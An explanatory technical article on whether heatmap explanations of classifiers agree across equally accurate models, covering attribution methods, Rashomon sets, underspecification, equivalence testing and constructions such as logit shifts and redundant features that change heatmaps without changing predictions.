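# Testing whether heatmap explanations stay the same across equally accurate models

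## Heatmaps and why an auditor compares them across models

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "fire engine". Most are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on labelled examples. The network ends by producing one raw score per class, the logit, written $f_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

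$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier's answer is "dog".

Nobody can look at a model's millions of weights and see why it classified a given picture as a dog. An explanation method is a procedure meant to explain such outputs. It takes a model and an input and returns a heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which scores each part of the input by its importance to the model's output. The scores for a photograph form a picture that can be laid over the original, while those for a row of a table, such as a loan application, form a list with one number per feature.

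Two models can receive very different heatmaps even when they are equally accurate, meaning that their accuracy on the same test data differs by no more than a stated tolerance. Anyone who uses a heatmap to judge a model needs to know how often this happens and what to conclude when it does.

### How the main methods compute a heatmap

The simplest method uses slopes. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this to neural networks by approximating the network near one image with a linear function. They used logits rather than probabilities because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. The heatmap shows the absolute value of the logit's derivative with respect to each pixel, $|\partial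 f_c / \partial x_i|$, using the largest value across the colour channels. Later work often calls this input gradient SimpleGrad.

Slopes have a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the input gradient gives $x$ no importance, although $x$ is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (for images, usually a black one) and accumulates the slopes on the straight line from there to the real input:

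$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the slope of $f$ with respect to feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the example, $x$ now receives the full score of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, builds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such stack, average the logit's gradient over the $Z$ positions of each map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and add the maps up:

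$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The ReLU in Grad-CAM keeps only evidence in favour of the class. For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph. Because the grid is so coarse, Grad-CAM heatmaps show blobs rather than the speckle seen in gradient heatmaps.

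Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the output score as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer, without loss. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, give a basic rule that amounts to

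$$R_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\,R_j$$

where $R$ is relevance and $s_{ij}$ is a share: neuron $i$'s contribution to neuron $j$, divided by the sum of all contributions to $j$. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below it, they get 4 and 2. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by something near zero, and often use different rules for different layers.

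Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. A patch's score is the drop in output when that patch is covered, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{covered}})$.

SHAP extends this idea from one patch at a time to all combinations of features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With $d$ features and $v(T)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $T$ are present, feature $i$ receives

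$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

This is the average change from adding $i$ when the features are added in random order. Calculating it exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most implementations for general models sample the combinations.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also switches parts of the input on and off at random. It then fits a simple model $g$, typically a linear one with few terms, to the classifier's responses by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(x_z) - g(z))^2 + \Omega(g)$. Here $z$ records which parts are on, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to versions close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Because LIME and sampled SHAP draw random variants, two runs on the same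 model and input can differ. An auditor has to measure this variation before attributing any difference to the models.

Heatmaps also depend on the explanation method's settings. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally between the two features with the baseline (0, 0), but gives it all to $x_2$ with the baseline (1, 0). Both answers are correct relative to their baselines, and the model is the same. Explanations also vary widely between methods. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A comparison between models is therefore only worth making if the method, the baseline and the output being explained (logit or probability) are identical for both.

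### The reviewer's case

Heatmaps have revealed problems that an accuracy figure missed. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on validation images from the same engine, but less well at test time, with 82% accuracy. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training data, 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the class sizes the same, the retrained model reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps were not the only evidence of gender bias, since the researchers could also count the men and women in the training data and see which people the model misclassified.

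*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a regulator who must approve a system that predicts people's income. The regulator can easily check accuracy by running the model on held-out data, examples that played no part in training. It is harder to check whether the model uses race as an important factor, so the regulator uses a heatmap. Now suppose the developer has noticed that the heatmap gives race a high score. Instead of repairing the model, he retrains it a little further, with an added penalty that lowers that score while accuracy stays the same, and submits the second model. The regulator sees good accuracy and a low score for race but, like many outside reviewers, often has neither the original model nor the training data to compare these results with.

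Heo and colleagues built a version of this on a standard income dataset. Their first classifier had high LRP scores for race and sex. The second had essentially the same accuracy, but its LRP scores no longer highlighted those features. They interpreted this as hiding the bias, which is plausible given how they made the model. However, equal accuracy and a changed heatmap are not enough to show this, since a model that had really stopped using race could produce the same results.

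The same problem can arise with an honest developer. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so a team that trains twice gets two different models, and the reviewer may happen to receive the one whose heatmap is clean. If the two models rely on different evidence, the heatmap may be a sound guide to the submitted model, but not to the next version the team trains on the same data. If they rely on the same evidence but the explanation method scores it differently, the reviewer should not have trusted the heatmap in the first place.

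People are willing to judge models by their heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers pairs of heatmaps, one from VGG-16 and one from the older AlexNet network, for images that both had classified correctly. The heatmaps combined Grad-CAM with a finer-grained gradient method. On a scale from −2 to +2, the workers rated VGG-16 as the more reliable by 1.27 on average. The experimenters could tell that the workers were right because VGG-16 scored 79.09 on the benchmark against AlexNet's 69.20. When two models are equally accurate, their scores can't confirm the viewer's choice, and a viewer who prefers one heatmap may only be responding to how sensible it looks.

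### Three tests that share the name robustness

Papers on this subject use "robust" and "stable" for at least three different properties. The tests for these properties change different things, and whether a steady heatmap is a good result depends on the test.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Result that favours the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation | The image, slightly | The model and its predicted class | The heatmap barely moves |
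| Weight randomisation | The weights, replaced with random numbers, so that predictions break | The image | The heatmap changes clearly |
| Model change at equal accuracy | The weights, through retraining or a deliberate search | The image and the model's accuracy | Depends on whether the two models rely on the same evidence |

Researchers have studied input perturbation the longest. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), showed that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter a gradient-based heatmap while the prediction stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), made heatmaps resemble target images they chose. They traced this weakness to the curvature of the network's output. Where the output curves sharply, a tiny change to the input changes the gradient a lot.

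Perturbing an image slightly and measuring how much its heatmap changes remains a standard test. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) propose a variant of Integrated Gradients that spreads credit more evenly wherever the gradients are noisy. They tested it on 100 images from ImageNet, a large public photo collection, perturbing each one at random 50 times and moving no input value by more than 0.1. For each image they recorded the largest distance between the original heatmap and a perturbed one. On the ResNet101 network, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.69 and the new method scored 0.000086, about 8,000 times lower.

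Much of that factor comes from the size of the numbers in the heatmaps. On a second measure, which divides by the heatmap's own magnitude and by the relative size of the perturbation, the scores were 30.3 and 1.07, still a 28-fold improvement. But a method could score well by returning nearly the same heatmap for every input, and Myana and colleagues warn that stability alone does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

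They also replaced the random perturbations with a search, like those in the two 2019 papers, for the perturbation that changes the heatmap most without changing the predicted class. The score for ordinary Integrated Gradients rose from 0.69 to 2.04. It is reasonable to expect a similar gap between accidental and deliberate changes to the model, with ordinary retraining playing the role of the random perturbations and the developer's actions in the income case playing the role of the search.

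These numbers don't answer the regulator's question, though, because Myana and colleagues computed each one inside a single trained network. A method can pass the input test perfectly and still produce different heatmaps for different models. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the same at every input, so perturbing the input cannot change an input-gradient heatmap, yet two linear models with different weights have different heatmaps.

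Weight randomisation, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), catches methods whose heatmaps hardly depend on the model. It isn't much help in the regulator's case either, because a model with random weights fails the accuracy check. Heo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, which had passed Adebayo's checks, could still produce misleading heatmaps for a model that had been altered but kept its accuracy. One altered model did this across the whole validation set, whereas an attack on the input has to start again for every image.

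The remaining test, changing the model while keeping accuracy equal, matches what the regulator faces and is the only one of the three without a fixed right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues set a rule for one extreme case. If two networks give equal outputs for every possible input, their heatmaps must be identical, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients and the plain input gradient obey it because both depend only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP breaks it, while Sarpong and Commey say LRP's standard rules satisfy it on certain architectures. But equal accuracy is a far weaker condition than equal outputs everywhere. Two models that tie on a test set can compute quite different functions, and a method that gave them identical heatmaps might be hiding a real difference.

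## What it means for two models to be equal

An auditor who calls two classifiers equal could mean any of five things. The table runs from the weakest to the strictest.

| The two models have the same | What can still differ | How an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, within a tolerance | Which inputs each model gets wrong | Run both on labelled test data |
| Label on every test input | How confident each model is | Run both on the same inputs, with or without correct labels |
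| Probabilities on every test input | Outputs on all other inputs, even slightly altered test images | Compare the probabilities, if the developer provides them |
| Outputs on all realistic data | Outputs on inputs that never occur in use | Test on fresh data from many sources, which can refute equality but not prove it |
| Outputs on every possible input | The weights and the internal arrangement | Prove it from the weights |

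Checking whether two models are equally accurate takes only one number per model. Two models assign equal labels when their predictions agree on 100% of the images, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) calls such models prediction-equivalent. Measuring agreement doesn't require the correct answers, so it can be done with unlabelled images.

Two models can assign the same label with very different confidence. One may give a photograph a 51% chance of being a dog and another 99%, and both will label it "dog". Comparing their probabilities requires a second tolerance, since two separately trained models almost never output exactly the same ones. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the inputs whose predicted risk changes by at least a chosen amount $\delta$. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, lists several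 measures that instead average the distance between two models' probabilities over all inputs. A count is safer because the average can be tiny even when a few inputs differ greatly. Models with identical probabilities can still have different logits. For example, logits of 12, 11 and 10 produce the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. This difference matters because many heatmaps explain the logit.

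For realistic data, an auditor can at best compare two models on a sample. If the models give the same label to 3,000 fresh images picked at random, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.1% of images from that source. This is weak evidence that they agree on images from a different hospital or camera, and no evidence that they agree on the unrealistic inputs that several explanation methods use, such as half-covered photographs and all-black baselines.

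Testing cannot prove that two models give the same output on every possible input, but a single input where they differ disproves it. A proof is easy in special cases, such as when one network is a copy of the other with its neurons in a different order. Implementation invariance, the rule from Sundararajan and colleagues, requires identical heatmaps only when the models are equal on every possible input.

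### How far equal accuracy is from equal labels

Take 1,000 test images and two models that each get 100 of them wrong. If they give the same wrong labels to the same 100 images, they agree everywhere. If they have no errors in common, each is right on the other's 100 mistakes, and they disagree on 200 images. Two models with 90% accuracy can therefore disagree on anything from 0 to 20% of inputs. In general, for error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$, the share $D$ of inputs with different labels satisfies

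$$|e_A - e_B| \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min(e_A + e_B,\ 1)$$

At 99% accuracy the ceiling drops to 2%, so equal accuracy is much more informative about very good models than about mediocre ones.

Real pairs tend to land near the middle of this range. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples. Even so, the disagreement rate was typically between 77% and 100% of the error rate. For two networks with 90% accuracy, that would be 8 to 10% of inputs.

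Jiang and colleagues attribute to calibration the fact that a network differs from the truth about as often as it differs from another retrained network. Suppose that, of the images that 30% of retrained networks label "cat", 30% really are cats. The true label then behaves like the answer of one more randomly chosen network.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can still disagree on many images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. Their accuracies clustered around 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, yet pairs disagreed on 16% of the validation images, about two thirds of the error rate. Disagreement was higher on ObjectNet, a collection that shows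 familiar objects in unusual settings. On the classes that the two collections share, pairs disagreed on about 25% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Agreement on a test set is therefore a poor guide to agreement on other realistic data.

If one model predicts "dog" and the other "fox", their heatmaps explain different classes and ought to differ. Discarding misclassified images doesn't remove all such disagreement, since *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports some between retrained networks even among correctly classified images. An auditor needs to report prediction agreement alongside accuracy, and to analyse the inputs with matching predictions separately.

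### The Rashomon set and predictive ambiguity

So far the comparison has been between two models, but a developer could have submitted any of a great many. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from a class of models $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers, and its most accurate member $h_0$. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error rate is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best:

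$$S_\varepsilon = \{\,h \in \mathcal{H} : \mathrm{err}(h) \le \mathrm{err}(h_0) + \varepsilon\,\}$$

Predictive ambiguity is the share of the $n$ inputs on which at least two models in the set disagree:

$$A_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,h(x_i) \ne h'(x_i)\ \text{for some}\ h, h' \in S_\varepsilon\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Marx and colleagues count only disagreements with $h_0$, which is equivalent because when two models disagree, at least one of them must differ from $h_0$.

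Their worked example has 100 data points in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers that are all as accurate as a linear classifier can be on these data:

| Group of 25 points | Correct label | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Each of the four models gets a different group wrong, so all have 75% accuracy and count as equal even with a tolerance of zero. Any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points. In every group, one model assigns a different label from the other three, so ambiguity is 100% and the label each point receives depends on which model the developer picked.

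In real data, models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on many individual predictions. In the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants, where the task is to predict reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

They could compute these figures exactly because their models were linear and an optimiser could search the whole set. Nobody can do this for neural networks, so researchers train a pool of networks and keep those within the tolerance. The ambiguity they measure is therefore a lower bound, which can rise but not fall as the pool grows. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) used such a pool and found that ambiguity reached about 50%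 among similarly accurate networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

### Why so many models tie

D'Amour and colleagues attribute the large number of equally accurate models to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Incidental choices, such as the random seed, then determine which model it returns.

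Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of roughly $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does 0.4 with 10 days. Both fit the early data equally well, but under the standard equations the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 40%.

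Neural networks are in a similar position, often with more weights than training examples. Correlated inputs add to the problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different selection of variants from the same clusters. The models did about equally well on British test participants. Their performance varied far more on non-British participants, and a model's performance on the British group hardly predicted its performance on the non-British group (rank correlation 0.135). When two features carry the same information, two equally accurate models can each use a different one, and correct heatmaps for those models would differ.

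Underspecification is a different problem from training data that reward a shortcut. If surgeons have drawn ink around most of the cancerous moles in a dataset, any highly accurate model will probably use the ink, and retraining won't change that. With underspecification, how much a model uses a shortcut varies from one training run to the next. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well, and their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then measured how strongly each version associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

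In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) call similarly performing models that differ only in their seed the "underspecification set". To explore this set, they trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets. It is narrower than the Rashomon set, because a deliberate search may find equally accurate models that ordinary retraining would practically never produce.

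### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance for calling two models equal depends on how large a difference in accuracy matters for the intended use, which someone has to judge. A tolerance is meaningless if it is smaller than the smallest difference the test set can resolve, which can be calculated.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for language models, and they apply equally to image classifiers. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent inputs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for 90% on 1,000 images is 0.95 percentage points. If two models took different tests, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. If they took the same test, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts the scores image by image. Only the images on which exactly one model is right then contribute to the difference. With $b$ images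 that only model A gets right and $c$ that only model B gets right, the standard error is approximately

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose A is right on 900 of 1,000 images and B on 910, with $b = 30$ images that only A gets right and $c = 40$ that only B gets right. The difference in accuracy is 1 point. Its standard error is 1.31 points unpaired but 0.84 paired, because the two models mostly get the same images wrong.

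Using a paired rather than an unpaired interval can change whether two models count as equal. The usual equivalence procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), treats them as equal if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the paired interval of −0.4 to +2.4 passes and the unpaired interval of −1.2 to +3.2 fails.

A common mistake is to declare two models equal because a test found no significant difference between them. The standard test is McNemar's, which compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with a threshold of 3.84. Here the value is 1.4, so the difference is not significant. But a test set of 100 images with $b = 3$ and $c = 4$ would also give a non-significant result, even though the 90% interval for the accuracy difference runs from −3.3 to +5.3 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the chance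 of detecting a real difference depends on its size, the size of the test set and how often the models agree. A developer who wants a "no significant difference" result can therefore get one by testing on very few images.

Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, properly tested whether two models were equally accurate. They compared two classifiers on 4,000 images from inside the digestive tract and measured accuracies of 92.12% and 91.70%. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.33 to +1.18 points, well inside their tolerance of 3 points. That tolerance was generous, though, because at 92% accuracy one model could make over a third more errors than the other and still count as equal. Their data would have supported a tolerance of 1.2 points.

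Tight tolerances need large test sets. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the images. An 80% chance of showing that their accuracies are equal within 1 point then requires about 8,600 images. Auditors planning a paired test should also avoid adapting a sample-size calculator meant for unpaired data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that one common way of doing this gives only about half the required number of items when the two models are close. Related test items, such as several photographs of one patient, carry less information than the same number of independent items. In one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

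There is little reason to require nearly identical test accuracy from retrained copies of one network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Almost all of this variation was luck with the particular test images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, and Jordan estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.033 points. He found much larger real differences when the test images came from a different source than the training images.

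Two models can also meet an overall tolerance but differ widely on one group. For example, a test set might have 900 images from group X and 100 from group Y. If one model is right on 90% of each group and the other is right on 92% of X and 72% of Y, both get 900 images right. So the auditor has to apply the tolerance to every class and group that matters, and small groups need extra images, since 90% accuracy on 100 images has a standard error of 3 points.

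Some of the variation between models in small groups is noise. D'Amour and colleagues examined ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final training stage. Accuracy varied more between models within some skin types than it did overall. Chance could easily account for the extra variation in one skin type, with 437 images (p = 0.29), but was a less likely explanation in another, with 798 (p = 0.03). The researchers called these results exploratory.

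## Why equal predictions do not determine the heatmap

Checking that two models give the same probabilities on every test input is usually the strictest comparison of outputs an auditor can make, but two models that pass can still receive completely different heatmaps. The easiest way to build such a pair uses a property of softmax, and the most general way works on almost any data with redundant features.

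### Adding the same amount to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to each of them changes no probability. The added amount doesn't have to be a constant. It can be any function $g(x)$ of the image, as long as every class gets the same amount:

$$\frac{e^{f_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{f_k+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{f_k}} = p_c$$

Adding $g$ to every logit leaves the probabilities the same for every possible input, realistic or not. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_c$ to $\nabla f_c + \nabla g$. Suppose the "dog" logit has a slope of 3 in a pixel on the dog's ear and 0 in a corner pixel. If $g$ has slopes of −3 and 5 in those pixels, the new heatmap assigns 0 to the ear pixel and 5 to the corner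 pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, a photo classifier, by adding the same term to every logit. The term depends only on the upper-left corner of the network's last stack of feature maps. The output probabilities stayed identical, but the Grad-CAM heatmap for a soccer ball moved to the upper-left corner of the photograph. The heatmaps for a different class, "maze", and for a dog in another picture moved there too. When Lerma and Lucas computed Grad-CAM from the probabilities instead of the logits, the modification didn't change the heatmaps.

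Further training would not undo the alteration, because the added term does not affect the loss. For the same reason, the loss does not prevent ordinary training from producing an arbitrary $g$. A companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023), warns that two training runs could yield the same probabilities but very different logit gradients, though it gives no measured example.

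Explaining the probability removes the problem. Its slope in a pixel $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

Adding $g$ changes both terms in the bracket by $\partial g/\partial x_i$, since the probabilities sum to 1, so the two changes cancel. But the bracket shrinks towards zero as the probability of the predicted class approaches 1, so confident predictions get very faint heatmaps. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities in general but allow that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, even though Grad-CAM is the method they had fooled. An auditor could instead explain the difference between two logits, such as $f_{\text{dog}} - f_{\text{cat}}$. There $g$ cancels too and the heatmap need not fade, but it explains only why the model scored "dog" higher than "cat".

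Methods that don't use gradients have the same weakness if they explain logits. An occlusion score, for example, changes by $g(x) - g(x_{\text{covered}})$.

### Shifting the input

A network can also compensate for a change in how its images are encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The two networks had the same weights and differed only in the first layer's biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum of pixels. For a shift $m$, a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gets the new bias $b - w^\top m$.

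Suppose a neuron has one input, weight 2 and bias 0.5. A pixel of 0.8 produces $2 \times 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1$. In a second network, the weight is the same but the pixel is −0.2 and the bias is 2.5, so the neuron also produces 2.1. Everything after the first layer is therefore identical, and both networks had 98.3% accuracy. The slope is 2 in both, but gradient × input, a popular method that multiplies the slope by the pixel value, gives the pixel 1.6 in the first network and −0.4 in the second.

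Kindermans and colleagues compared several methods, using both this uniform shift and a patterned one that added a checkerboard image:

| Method | Uniform shift | Patterned shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Same heatmap | Same heatmap |
| Guided Backprop and PatternNet, two relatives of the gradient | Same | Same |
| Gradient × input | Different | Different |
| LRP | Different | Different |
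| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Same | Different |
| PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the variation in the data | Same | Same |

With the patterned shift, the checkerboard itself appeared in the heatmaps that changed.

For Integrated Gradients, the heatmaps differ mostly because of how the baseline is set. In the second encoding, zero means white, so an all-zero baseline compares the digit with a white image in one network and a black image in the other. If the auditor defines the baseline as a picture and puts it through each model's preprocessing, both $x - x'$ and the slopes along the path agree, even for the checkerboard. Gradient × input and LRP have no baseline to adjust, so the auditor has to treat the preprocessing as part of the model and explain both models in terms of the original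 pixels.

### A redundant feature

Even with a fixed encoding and a fixed baseline, models that make equal predictions can have different heatmaps when the data contain redundant features. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants on gender ($x_1$, −1 for women and 1 for men), income ($x_2$) and taxes paid ($x_3$). Everyone pays 40% tax, so $x_3 = 0.4x_2$. The bank's first model has weights $w = (0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and relies heavily on gender.

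Now add any multiple $c$ of the vector $(0, 0.4, -1)$ to the weights. The score becomes

$$w^\top x + c\,(0.4x_2 - x_3) = w^\top x + c \cdot 0 = w^\top x$$

The two models give every applicant the same score, whatever the value of $c$. For a woman and a man who each have an income of 0.5 (as a fraction of the highest income) and taxes of 0.2, the results are:

| $c$ | Weights (gender, income, taxes) | Woman's score | Man's score | Gender's share of the gradient heatmap |
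|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | −0.85 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 10 | (0.9, 4.1, −10) | −0.85 | 0.95 | 6% |
| 1,000 | (0.9, 400.1, −1,000) | −0.85 | 0.95 | 0.06% |

If the bank approves applicants with positive scores, it rejects the woman and approves the man whichever of the three models it uses. Anders and colleagues used $c = 1{,}000$ on synthetic applicants, and only the financial features appeared to matter in the altered model's heatmap.

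Gradient × input is no more reliable here. With $c = 10$, it gives the woman's features scores of −0.9, 2.05 and −2.0. An auditor who knows that taxes follow from income can add the last two and recover the original 0.05. That works with three named columns, but nobody can list the redundancies among thousands of pixels.

In this linear example, the weight on gender never falls and only looks small beside the others. A nonlinear model can make the gradient for gender zero. For example, replacing $0.9x_1$ in the score with $1.35x_1 - 0.45x_1^3$ still gives 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women, but the slope is exactly zero at both values. The input gradient therefore gives gender no importance, even though changing $x_1$ from −1 to 1 still raises the score by 1.8. We can't rule out this model from the data, because no applicant has a gender value between −1 and 1.

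### The general theorem

Anders and colleagues extend the argument to images and curved models. They assume that realistic inputs lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface inside the $D$-dimensional space of all inputs. For a sheet of paper in a room, $d$ is 2 and $D$ is 3. For images, $D$ is the number of pixel values, and $d$ is the number of independent ways to change a realistic image slightly while keeping it realistic, such as slanting a digit or thickening its strokes.

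Their theorem shows that for any classifier with bounded slopes and any target heatmap, there is a second classifier that gives the same output as the first everywhere on the surface, and whose gradient heatmap has a mean squared error of at most $d/D$ from the target.

To see why, choose coordinates near a realistic image so that $d$ directions run along the surface and the other $D-d$ point away from it. The outputs on the surface fix the slopes along it, so both classifiers share those. The slopes away from it are free. One can add a term that is zero on the surface and rises as an input leaves it, as $c\,(0.4x_2 - x_3)$ does in the loan example. Most of the proof consists in showing that such terms, chosen separately around each image, join into one smooth function. The second classifier then matches the target exactly in $D-d$ directions. After rescaling both heatmaps so that every score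 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the squared error in each remaining direction is at most 1:

$$\mathrm{MSE} \le \frac{1}{D}\big(d \cdot 1 + (D-d)\cdot 0\big) = \frac{d}{D}$$

For MNIST, $D$ is 28 × 28 = 784. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates $d$ from the distances between neighbouring images and gets 7 to 13, depending on how many neighbours are used. If $d$ is 13, the bound is 0.017. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a different estimator and gets about 97 for the same images, which raises the bound to 0.12.

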